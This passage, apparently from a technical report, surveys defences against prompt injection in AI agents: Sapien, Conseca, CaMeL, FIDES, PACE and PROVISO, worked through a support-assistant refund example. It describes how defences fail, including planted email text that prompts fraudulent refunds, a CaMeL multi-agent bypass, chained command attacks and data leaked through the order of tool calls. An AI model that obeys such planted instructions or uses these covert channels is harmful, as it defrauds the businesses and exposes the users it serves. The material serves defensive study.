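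The report should give both the share of tries that succeeded and the share of scenarios that the attackers broke at least once. The first can be very low even when the second is high. With filters on, the older Shade attacker succeeded in only 0.39% of its tries against Opus 5 but still broke 11 of the 40 scenarios. A harmful action should count as a success even if the agent reports it to the user afterwards.

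The company should also test whether the assistant can still do its ordinary work, because an assistant that ignores every email would pass any test of resistance. Strict CaMeL, described earlier, blocked all the data injection attacks but completed little more than a third of its tasks. The company should run a few hundred genuine emails through the assistant with each candidate model and filter, then count how many the assistant answers properly and how many the filter stops. It should repeat both this test and the resistance test whenever it changes the model or the harness, because a change can lower resistance as well as raise it.

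A good test result covers only the attackers who took part. Tests that assume the attacker already controls the model avoid this problem, but they measure the limits placed around the model, not its resistance to planted instructions.

### What the support company can conclude

If the support assistant resists attacks as well as Fable 5.1 does on the fixed benchmark, 0.1% of them will succeed. At ten malicious emails a day, the company should expect 3.65 successes from 3,650 attempts a year. If each success leads to a single refund of at most $200, the expected loss is at most $730 a year, probably less than the company would spend on preventing it.

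A leak of customer records is different, since even one may be unacceptable. To keep the chance of any successful attack in a year below 1%, the formula requires a success rate below about 1 in 363,000. Testing cannot realistically establish such a low rate. If n independent tests produce no successful attacks, the company can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n, so it would need around 1.1 million tests with no successful attack. Those tests would also have to use attacks as good as those criminals will write next year.

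The company should still choose a resistant model and switch on the filters, because they cost little and reduce the risk on all six paths. It can rely mainly on them where a successful attack costs $200. It shouldn't remove the limits on which records the assistant can read or what the assistant can save in memory, because a single successful attack there could affect many customers.

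## Limiting actions to what the task needs

The limits described so far stay the same whatever the assistant is doing. The support assistant can issue a $200 refund even when the customer only wants to know the opening hours. Whether a payment is right depends on the task. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a personal assistant with a tool for sending money. The assistant needs the tool if the user asks it to "refund the person who sent me money last week", but a payment would be theft if the user had asked for a summary of the inbox. A fixed rule has to allow payments in both cases or forbid them in both.

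The same action can be an attack or a legitimate part of a task, so examining the action more closely does not settle which it is. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed all 45 attacker goals in two collections of prompt injection tests and found a plausible legitimate reason for each. For example, emailing someone's passport and bank details to an outside address counts as an attack in one test, but the user might have hired an agency to apply for a visa.

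A context policy is a rule, fixed for the current task, that sets which actions the system may take and with which arguments. Code outside the model checks each proposed tool call against the policy. If a hijacked model proposes a forbidden payment, the code blocks it.

### Conseca: a policy written from trusted text

Nobody could write a policy by hand for every request that a general-purpose assistant might receive. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, propose that a language model write it. Their system, Conseca, works as follows:

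1. The user makes a request.
2. A separate model, the policy generator, reads the request, the tools' documentation and any other context that the developer has marked as trusted. It does not see web pages, the text of emails or other outside content.
3. For each tool, the generator writes whether the agent may use it, what conditions the arguments must meet, and the reason in plain English.
4. Ordinary code checks every call against these conditions. If it blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try something else.

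In one example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice's account, to work addresses, and with "urgent" in the subject line. The policy also forbids deleting email, which the task doesn't require.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype of Conseca on 20 tasks involving files and email. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an email containing a request to forward messages about security flaws. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails". One planted email is too few to show how often Conseca would stop an attack, but the test does show that Conseca can allow an action in one task and block it in another.

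The developer has to be careful about what to trust. The prototype trusted file and folder names, so an instruction planted in the name of a downloaded file would reach the policy generator.

### Sapien: a policy that follows the steps of the task

Conseca checks each call on its own. That isn't enough for last week's refund, because the generator writes the policy before the agent has read the transaction history, which contains the right recipient and amount. The policy would have to either allow payments of any amount to anyone or block all payments. Sapien, which Tiffany and colleagues developed at Google, lets a rule depend on earlier calls and their results.

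A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls with a regular expression, a compact notation that programmers normally use to search for patterns in text. Its main elements are:

- `a . b` for a, then b;
- `a + b` for either a or b;
- `a*` for any number of calls to a, including none;
- `a || b` for both, with their steps mixed in any order;
- `1` for no call at all;
- `a@x` for a call to a whose arguments and result Sapien saves under the name x;
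- `defer(g)` for a part of the policy that the generator will write later, from instructions that g supplies.

Let L be the set of complete sequences that the policy permits, and h the calls the agent has made so far. Sapien allows a new call c only if there is some continuation w, possibly empty, for which

h · c · w ∈ L.

The calls so far plus the new one must form the beginning of a permitted sequence. Under `read_inbox . send_email`, the agent cannot send an email until it has read the inbox, and then it can send only one.

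Saved results let the generator write a rule before anyone knows the values it will apply to. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices, then allows one payment to Acme for an amount on that list. The generator writes conditions like the one on the amount as short Python functions called predicates. Predicates rely on the data they check, so an attacker who can add a false invoice to the list can change the amount the policy allows.

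Sometimes even the kind of action is unknown at the start. If a user asks the agent to do the tasks on an online to-do list, the first version of the policy permits only one call, to fetch that page. The rest of the policy is deferred until the agent has the page, when the policy generator reads the list and writes rules for the tasks on it. Without deferral, the policy would have to permit every tool as soon as the agent had fetched the page.

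Code can't check whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. For conditions like this, a predicate can call a model that receives only the document and the email and answers a narrow yes-or-no question. An attacker might fool this model with text hidden in the document, but a "yes" satisfies only that one condition. The other rules would still limit the agent to a single email to the person the user named.

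### Enforcement by an automaton

Before the agent starts, Sapien converts the regular expression into a finite automaton, which is a set of states connected by arrows. Each state marks a point in the task, and each arrow is a call that the agent may make from there. Sapien blocks any call that doesn't match an arrow from the current state.

This gets more complicated when a call could belong to two parts of the policy. Suppose a user wants the agent to forward an invoice from Acme to the accounts department and to answer a question from Bob. Each job takes a mailbox search followed by an action, and the agent may mix the two jobs. Sapien cannot tell which job the first search is for, so it keeps every possibility open as a pair (q, ρ), where q is the state and ρ (rho) is the set of saved values:

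1. The agent searches for "Bob". Sapien now has two pairs. One treats the result as the invoice search and the other as the search for Bob's question.
2. The agent searches for "Acme". In each pair this must be the other search, so there are still two pairs, with the results swapped.
3. The agent tries to forward message 9. A predicate requires this message to be an Acme invoice from the invoice search. That is true in only one pair, so Sapien allows the call and discards the other pair.
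4. The agent replies to message 7, and Sapien checks it against the search for Bob's question in the remaining pair.

When Sapien blocks a call, it reports the argument that failed and the predicate to the agent. A check takes less than a millisecond unless it queries a model.

### Tests on a fully hijacked agent

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on two benchmarks. The first, from *AgentDojo* (2024), has 97 tasks and 629 attack cases, and most of the tasks take five turns or fewer. The second, Toolathlon, comes from *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) and has 108 tasks in 32 applications. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 needed about 27 turns per task. Programs check the final state of the files and accounts to see whether the agent succeeded.

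Tiffany and colleagues paired every AgentDojo task with every attacker goal in the same setting, such as banking, which gave 949 attacks. Toolathlon had no attacks, so they wrote 212. In one, the user wants a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a "strong hire".

The researchers assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, then checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every yes-or-no question to a model got the answer the attacker wanted, and that a deferred part of a policy permitted everything if the attacker could have influenced the text it depended on. The results therefore don't depend on how well the model resists planted instructions. The researchers searched for ways through each policy with automated checks, including a search by another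 model, and judged the remaining cases by hand. They may have missed some ways through, so the true percentages could be slightly lower.

For comparison, a model wrote a tool allowlist for each task. An allowlist names the permitted tools but doesn't restrict how the agent uses them. The table gives the share of attacks that each kind of policy ruled out. The Toolathlon columns cover 40 attacks on a random sample of 20 tasks.

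| Model | AgentDojo, allowlist | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon, allowlist | Toolathlon, Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |

Across all 212 Toolathlon attacks, run only with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 64.6% and the allowlist 32.4%. Allowlists did much worse on Toolathlon because its attacks use the same tools as the task. An agent that has to write a summary file needs a file-writing tool, which the attacker can also use.

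More than 80% of the attacks that got past Sapien on each benchmark depended on the meaning of text, which code can't judge. A policy can restrict which file the agent writes to, but it can't ensure that the interview summary in that file is honest. On AgentDojo, 36% of the successful attacks had the same goal of making the agent output a certain sentence, which no limit on tool calls can prevent. On Toolathlon, the other 16% succeeded because the generator had written a looser policy than it could have, for example by allowing changes anywhere in a folder when the task involved one file.

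Sapien had little effect on ordinary work. Depending on the model, the agent completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than with no policy. On Toolathlon, its success rate stayed within 4% of the no-policy rate. Some tasks failed because the generated policy didn't match the data, as when a policy specified "London Luxury Hotel" and the database had "London Luxury".

The main drawback is that tasks take longer. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy. AgentDojo tasks took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12 to 62 without a policy. For a short task, writing the policy can take longer than doing the work.

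### Allowlists, Progent and CSAgent

An allowlist is quicker to write than a Sapien policy, but it can block legitimate work as well as let attacks through. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out an emailed to-do list. The model writing the allowlist left out the email tool because the tool could leak data, so the agent couldn't send a reply that the list asked for, and the task failed. Sapien set its email rule after the agent had read the list, and permitted email only to the list's sender.

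Progent takes another approach to information that arrives during the task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model write rules for tools and their arguments, then propose changes as results come in. Suppose it wants to replace policy P with P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, a program called an SMT solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A new policy takes effect automatically if it allows nothing that the old one didn't. If it adds any permission, it needs approval. In AgentDojo, only 6% of policy changes added permissions. An attacker could still use a false tool result to make the model remove a permission that the task needs, but this would only stop the work.

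With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The solver contributed little to this result, because Shi and colleagues had set Progent to approve every policy change. A policy written at the start and never changed reduced the rate to 2.5%, and the rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every added permission. Progent did much worse against the data injection attacks described earlier.

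Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* against writing policies while the agent is running. They had a model write policies for the same AgentDojo tools several times with its randomness setting at zero, and the average similarity between versions was only about 0.76. Different policies can be equally safe, but someone who reviews one learns little about the next.

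In a system called CSAgent, developers use a model before release to help them write policies that limit an agent's actions. Each policy covers one function and one purpose. For example, an agent clearing out temporary files may delete only old files in temporary folders, whereas an agent told by the user to delete a particular file may delete only that one. When a request arrives, a model works out the user's purpose, and CSAgent looks up the matching policy.

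CSAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 47.18% to 1.97%. But the agent also completed fewer tasks under attack, 35.48% compared with 53.75% without CSAgent. Gong and colleagues stopped a task as soon as CSAgent blocked a call, so the loss would probably be smaller in a product that lets the agent try again or asks the user.

| System | When the model writes the policy | What a rule can depend on | Main drawback |
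|---|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | at the start of the task | the tool | allows any use of a permitted tool |
| Conseca | at the start of the task | the tool and its arguments | cannot use facts that the agent finds later |
| Progent | at the start, with changes during the task | the tool and its arguments | someone has to judge each added permission |
| CSAgent | before release | the tool, its arguments, the user's purpose and the state of the system | developers have to foresee each purpose |
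| Sapien | at the start, except for deferred parts | the tool, its arguments, earlier calls and their results | writing the policy can take longer than a short task itself |

Sapien let about 5% to 7% of the AgentDojo attacks through in a test in which every attempt to hijack the agent was assumed to have already worked. Its results are therefore not comparable with the lower attack success rates for Progent and CSAgent (1.0% and 1.97%).

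### Using one model to restrain another

Tiffany and colleagues argue that a language model can write the policy for an agent, even if language models are too unreliable to run without one, because the generator works under much safer conditions than the agent. The generator reads only the request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker who plants text in an email cannot reach it. It also has a narrower job, translating one request into rules, while the agent makes dozens of decisions in a row and can drift further from the task with each one.

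This protects well against attackers, except where a deferred part makes the generator read outside text, but it protects less well against mistakes. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) examined policies that models wrote from English descriptions. When a policy should have depended on who owned something, the basic method left out that condition 60% of the time. A rule meant for "the assigned nurse" could then cover every nurse. Such policies run without errors, so a developer who only checks that they run won't notice the problem.

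Sapien's generator seems to make fewer serious mistakes. It reviews its draft policy before the agent starts, and loose policies accounted for only 1.8% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon. However, the same model wrote the policy and ran the agent in each of these tests. If a model misreads a request, it may well write a policy that allows the resulting mistake. Using a different model to write the policy would reduce this risk, though not for ambiguous requests.

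### Vague requests and delegated tasks

A vague request produces a broad policy. "Handle my inbox" could justify almost anything the email tools can do. Even "reply to Bob" is ambiguous if the inbox has two Bobs, and one of them may be an attacker who chose the name to create this ambiguity. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version of Sapien could ask the user which Bob they mean.

Requests that leave decisions to someone else's text are harder to secure. *Trident* (2026) distinguishes requests by how much they leave open. A request to tell Jane that the user will be 15 minutes late leaves nothing open. A request to finish the catering jobs in Jane's email specifies the subject but not the actions. A request to do what Jane's email says specifies only where to look, so no policy can always distinguish what the user wants from what an attacker wants.

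Sapien's deferred parts have this weakness, since anyone who can edit the to-do list can influence the rules. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has chosen to rely on the list, as if its text were part of the request. That is reasonable for a list that only the user can edit, but less convincing for a page where strangers can comment, because the user may trust the page's owner without having thought about the commenters.

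Most benchmarks don't test limits on an agent's actions well. *AgentDyn* (2026) criticises them for leaving out open-ended tasks and outside text containing instructions the agent should follow. Its 60 tasks include both, and it adds 560 attack cases. Almost all of the ten defences it tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work.

*Trident* proposes policies with blanks. For the catering job, a rule might permit one payment of up to $5,000 to an account in the company's vendor records. The caterer's email can affect which vendor gets the money, but it can't introduce a new account. The model that plans the work never reads the email. It sends questions, such as whether the email contains an invoice, to a second model, whose answers are limited to a short fixed list.

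This makes it possible to calculate how much control an attacker has. If the planning model can receive at most β (beta) bits of information through these answers and σ bits through feedback such as a blocked call, the attacker can choose between at most

2^(β+σ)

different sequences of visible actions. Three yes-or-no answers and no feedback would give the attacker at most eight. The bound comes with a machine-checked proof. It doesn't make all eight harmless, since the email could still inflate the caterer's bill up to the $5,000 limit.

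Trident completed 54% to 74% of tasks under attack on a new benchmark where some steps have to be chosen based on outside text. No tested attack succeeded when a person could review the exceptions.

### Harm from calls that the policy allows

Calls that are harmless one at a time can do damage together. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of sending hundreds of emails, which can flood an inbox. Several payments can also each stay below a limit but exceed it in total. Sapien and Trident policies can prevent this by restricting the number of calls, but only if the policy's author thinks to include that restriction.

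Combinations are much harder to foresee when the agent uses a command line. In *MOSAIC*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which one routine command changes a setting on the computer and a later command acts on that setting, producing a result the user never asked for, such as running an attacker's code. They built 101 combinations into ordinary programming jobs and tried them on five coding agents, each with five models. The attacks succeeded in 96.59% of 2,525 trials, and the rate hardly varied between models.

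Neither Progent nor CaMeL changed the attacks' success rate in Claude Code. CaMeL had no effect because the setting passes through the computer's files, not from one tool call to another. Wu and colleagues did not test Sapien, but its policies would probably miss these attacks too, unless the policy generator had information about how the commands affect each other.

Policies are much better suited to tools with one clear effect than to tools that run commands or code. A payment tool's arguments show who gets the money and how much, while a command or code can do almost anything. For the Toolathlon tests, Tiffany and colleagues blocked a tool that ran any Python code and required each Sapien policy to restrict which terminal commands the agent could run. If an agent needs an unrestricted command line, a sandbox protects it better than a policy does.

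A hijacked agent can also leak information through the choices that a policy leaves open. If it may make n different calls in any order, the order can carry up to log₂(n!) bits. Eight calls have 40,320 possible orders, which is enough to reveal a four-digit PIN to someone who can see the calls arrive. Sapien does not prevent leaks through the order or timing of calls. Policies that fix the order would stop leaks through order, but the agent would then fail more often when it had to change its plan. In most systems these leaks matter less than leaks through the text of an email, which can carry far more data.

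### A policy for one refund

Unlike a personal assistant, the support assistant takes requests from strangers. If a model wrote the policy from the customer's email, an attacker could ask for a permissive one. The company should therefore write the policies itself, as in CSAgent, with one for each common kind of ticket. This is practical for an assistant that does the same few jobs 300 times a day. Any customer can still trigger the refund policy by asking for a refund, so that policy has to be safe no matter who triggers it.

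In Sapien's notation, the policy for a ticket that may lead to one refund could be:

```
read_record(address=SENDER)@rec
. (1 + refund(order=PREDICATE(eligible)))
. send_email(to=SENDER)
```

The harness fills in SENDER with the address the email came from. The predicate `eligible` checks that the order is in the saved record, that the customer paid for it in the last 60 days, and that the company hasn't already refunded it. The `1` makes the refund optional. (A complete policy would also cover mailbox searches and parcel tracking.)

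Suppose a customer claims that two orders arrived broken, although both arrived intact, and hidden text in the email persuades the assistant to refund them without asking questions:

| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sender's record | allowed | it is the first step |
| Refund order 1041, $180 | allowed, wrongly | the order is eligible, and the policy cannot tell that the goods are intact |
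| Refund order 1042, $150 | blocked | only an email can follow a refund |
| Email the sender | allowed | it is the last step |

Both orders are real, and both amounts are below the $200 cap, so the cap alone would have let the customer take $330. But the customer can write again tomorrow about order 1042. That email would open a new ticket and the policy would start over, so the company still needs the daily limit on refunds and the rule of one refund per order, which apply across all tickets.

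To prevent the first refund as well, the company could make `eligible` also require that the warehouse has logged a return or the courier has reported the parcel lost. Honest customers with broken goods would then have to send them back before getting a refund.

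## Limiting actions by where their data came from

Information-flow control restricts an agent's actions based on the data that led to them, whereas a context policy restricts them based on the task. The harness labels each piece of data by origin and secrecy, carries the labels along as the agent works, and uses them to decide which actions to block. It doesn't have to recognise an attack. If a stranger's text could have prompted a payment, the harness blocks the payment regardless of how the text is worded.

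### Two labels and a rule for combining them

The method is much older than language models. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, build on work that Dorothy Denning published in 1976. Each value carries an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a secrecy label, which can be a list of the people who may read it. When the agent combines two values x and y, the result x ⊔ y takes the more restrictive label of each kind:

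- T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted.
- R(x ⊔ y) = R(x) ∩ R(y), where R is the set of permitted readers, so only someone who may read both inputs may read the result.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see them yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only people allowed to read both may read anything it writes. That leaves {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the harness won't automatically send the reply to Marco. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the permitted readers would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the reply could be sent.

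Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context shaped a model's output, so the harness gives the output the combined label of everything the model has read. The agent's reply to Marco gets that label even if it doesn't mention sales.

Ordinary code then checks the labels before each tool call. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, requires the call and all its arguments to be trusted.
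- Data may go out only if every recipient is among its permitted readers.

The second rule limits where a hijacked agent can send data, but it doesn't prevent the hijacking. A policy can also combine the labels. In Microsoft's coding example, an agent that has read both a stranger's bug report and private code may not post in public, because posting would complete the lethal trifecta. An agent that has read only one of them can continue without asking for approval.

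### Labelling the support assistant's email

Applied to the support assistant, the first rule stops fraudulent refunds, along with all the others:

1. The session begins with the system prompt, so the context is trusted.
2. The harness adds the customer's email. Anyone could have written it, so the context becomes untrusted.
3. The assistant reads the customer's orders. The billing system wrote these, but the context stays untrusted, because adding trusted data never raises the label.
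4. The model proposes a refund, and the harness blocks it.

Every session starts with an email, so the assistant could never refund anyone.

The company can recover some of this function by keeping the email away from the model that plans the work. The harness stores the subject and body in a variable, and the planning model receives only the variable's name, the sender's address and the time of arrival. The address is enough for it to look up the sender's orders. The harness also puts the free-text fields in the customer's record into variables. To find out what the customer wants, the planning model calls a second model, which reads the email but has no tools. This quarantined model must choose from a fixed list: a refund, a delivery question or something else. For the first two, it must also choose one of the sender's own orders.

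If the customer has four orders, there are 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 possible answers. The answer still comes from an untrusted email, but the company can make an exception and let the planning model act on it, because a choice among nine answers can't carry an instruction. An attacker who hides text in the email can't use it to request a refund to another account or access to someone else's record. The hidden text could still cause the refund to be chosen, as any customer could by asking, so the company still needs the rules about which orders are eligible.

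The quarantined model can also draft the reply, which the harness sends to the customer without showing it to the planning model. This leaves a smaller vulnerability, because a customer could plant text that makes the draft promise free replacements for life, then hold the company to that promise. The company could use standard replies for anything involving money, and emails in the "something else" category would go to staff.

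### CaMeL

Willison proposed this division between two models in April 2023 and called it the Dual LLM pattern. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues pointed out a gap in it and proposed CaMeL to close it. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the gap is that the quarantined model can return a false value. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he wanted at the last meeting. CaMeL works as follows:

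1. The planning model reads only the user's request and other trusted text, such as tool descriptions. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When a step requires understanding a text, the program calls the quarantined model, which returns a value of a set type, such as an email address.
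4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and passes the tags on to anything derived from it. (CaMeL calls the tags capabilities, but they aren't the unforgeable references that Hardy preferred.)
5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tags and allows or refuses the call. The system can also ask the user.

A simplified plan might be:

```
notes   = read_notes(meeting="last")
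title   = quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
send_file(fetch(title), to=address)
```

An attacker who can edit the meeting notes can't add a line to the plan, because the planning model never reads the notes. The attacker can still change `address`, which was the gap in the Dual LLM pattern. CaMeL tags the address as coming from the notes, so a policy can require a known address or the user's approval.

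Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the first part of this protection as control-flow integrity, which means the agent can follow only a plan fixed by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside data can decide which branch of the plan the agent takes but can't add a branch, however persuasive the planted text is. Protection for the values inside the plan depends on policies that someone has to write, which is why CaMeL without policies let through a quarter of the agent data injection attacks in the tests described earlier.

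The guarantee also assumes that everything the planning model reads is trustworthy. A poisoned tool description would directly affect the plan, so CaMeL depends on the component checks that come before it.

#### Protection and lost tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured CaMeL with newer models, in systems where a coordinating agent hands jobs to specialised ones. They split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks per model, with no security policies switched on:

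| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without an added defense, which mainly shows how weak these fixed attacks are now. The case for using CaMeL with a strong model therefore depends on attacks that the benchmark leaves out.

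CaMeL's drawbacks are easier to measure. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models seem to be better at writing a program for data they haven't seen. The models also need to know the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers had to add it to every tool description. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt.

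The few attacks that still worked all exploited the loss of the label showing where data came from when one agent passed a request to another. In a demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and the applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but its program pasted the summary, instruction included, into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it included the email in its plan and sent it. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

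Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each request between agents into an instruction, which may not depend on any tool result, and a set of variables that keep their labels. No attack then succeeded on any model. The change lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

CaMeL writes its whole plan as a program before it starts, so software can also check the plan first. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts the program into a finite automaton and tests it against rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan breaks a rule, the planning model gets the sequence of steps that broke it and tries again before the agent calls any tool. The check treats loops cautiously, so it can reject some safe plans.

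### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, keeps the ordinary agent loop. The planning model chooses one call at a time and can take account of trusted results as they arrive:

1. When a tool returns a result, the harness compares the label of each field with the label of the context.
2. It shows the model any field that wouldn't make the context's label more restrictive. It puts the other fields in variables and shows only their names.
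3. The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model extract something from it into a new variable.
4. The model can also open a variable, but the context then takes on that variable's label.
5. The policy check runs before every tool call.

FIDES can also label a value by how much information it can hold. A yes-or-no answer holds one bit, a choice from a list holds a few more, and free text can hold any amount. A policy can then allow a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but block a paragraph from the same email. The support company made this exception for its list of nine.

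The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is that secret data never flows directly to a place where the attacker can see it. It doesn't cover what an attacker can infer from the agent's choice of calls. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that would cover this, but it would practically forbid any publicly visible action once the agent had read a secret. Like CaMeL, FIDES assumes that the user's messages, the system prompt and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

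Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The percentages show tasks completed with no attack under way, and the last column counts attacks that worked, after a manual review of the benchmark's scoring:

| Set-up | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Labels and policies, nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
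| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Averaged over the four settings, labels and policies alone cut task completion from 84% to 42%, and hiding data in variables raised it to 50%. The loss is still large, but GPT-4o is an old model and often mishandled the variables. With o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over labels and policies alone rose from 8 points to 16.

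The zeros in the last column depend on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. An operator has no list of the fields attackers will use and has to work out who could have written each field.

Completed tasks can also be misleading. One task told the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transactions' subject lines were hidden in variables that the agent never opened. It judged a transaction suspicious only because the amount was large, and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success.

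Developers can already try FIDES, which Microsoft (2026) included in its Agent Framework in May as an experimental feature. GitHub's Copilot CLI also has experimental support for it for a few tools. GitHub's MCP server can now label its results, marking everything from public projects as untrusted and everything from private ones as trusted. Trusting everything from private projects is too generous, because a colleague may have pasted a stranger's bug report into one.

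### PACE, AGATE and PROVISO

Three systems from 2026 try to interfere less with legitimate work. They let the agent read outside text freely and focus their checks on the moment just before it runs a tool.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that some attacks first become visible in the arguments of an actual call. For example, a skill's code might always send an email. The harmless version's instructions supply a fixed text, while the malicious version's tell the model to copy a password into the message. The code is the same in both, and a reviewer can easily miss the difference in the instructions, but the password appears in the call's arguments.

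PACE runs two checks on each call. The first builds a graph of where the arguments came from and looks for a path from untrusted or secret data to a dangerous effect. If there is one, the check proposes the least disruptive way to break the path, which is usually to block the call. The second converts the user's request into a limited permission, with a purpose, a budget and an expiry time, and checks whether the call's effects fall within it. This check resembles the policies written from the user's request. It accounted for most of the security gains when the researchers switched off parts of the system one at a time.

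Across eight benchmarks and three families of models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. It lowered task completion by at most three percentage points, far less than CaMeL or FIDES did. However, the mathematical guarantee applies to a different version, in which a cut is final. The tested version can restore a blocked call if the user's request authorises it, which probably helps explain why so few tasks fail.

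An adaptive attacker also failed against PACE on all 30 targets outside the user's request. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and an attacker with a true success rate of almost 10% could still fail 30 times in a row.

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates who authorised an action from where its data came from. In one example, a maintenance guide tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a public internet record, but the value is a password. The agent is allowed to read the file and update the record, so a check on permissions alone would allow both steps.

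AGATE stores fingerprints of the passages the agent reads and searches for matches in what the agent sends out. If a person approves an action, the approval covers only that action's exact arguments, for a limited time and number of uses. AGATE does not use a language model to make the decision. It works with OpenClaw and two other harnesses without changes to their code, though how much it can block depends on the harness.

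AGATE's matching blocked at least one step in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing jobs, because legitimate work also copies text from one place to another. It also let data through when an argument was rewritten. The main attack results come from a fixed set of 153 attack chains, so they don't measure how often an attacker who deliberately rewrote arguments to get past the matching would succeed.

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed rules with a trained network. For example, a user wants a bill paid to account B, but a line planted in the bill redirects the money to account C. The agent can take the amount from the bill, but only the user can name the recipient. PROVISO receives the trusted text, the outside text, the proposed payment and an alternative, each marked with its role. It estimates the value of both actions and carries out the one it rates higher. The alternative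 can be a refusal or a different way to continue the task without making the proposed payment.

PROVISO beat the best competing defence by 13.84 points of F1 on a benchmark of malicious skills and by 7.07 points on one of unsafe tool calls. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. On AgentDojo, no competing defence did better on both security and completed tasks. These are standard benchmarks with fixed attacks. PROVISO also chose between two ways of continuing by first running both in a copy of the environment, which is easy in a benchmark but hard with a real bank account. It also has to be trained separately for each kind of use.

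PROVISO has no rule that a payment's recipient must come from the user. It learns from examples to prefer payments whose recipient does, so an attack unlike those examples might get past it.

### Building origin into the model

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) goes further and changes the language model itself. In an ordinary model, attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others, depends only on the tokens' content and position. The paper's provenance-aware transformers also give every token a number for its origin: 0 for the operator's instructions, 1 for the model's own earlier output, 2 for the user and 3 for outside material. The application assigns the numbers, so an attacker can't change them by imitating a system message.

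The model uses the origin in two ways. It adds a learned marker for the origin to each token, with an adjustable strength so that later processing doesn't drown it out. It also adds a learned term to the attention score between tokens i and j:

score(i, j) = hᵢ · hⱼ / √d + b(rᵢ, rⱼ),

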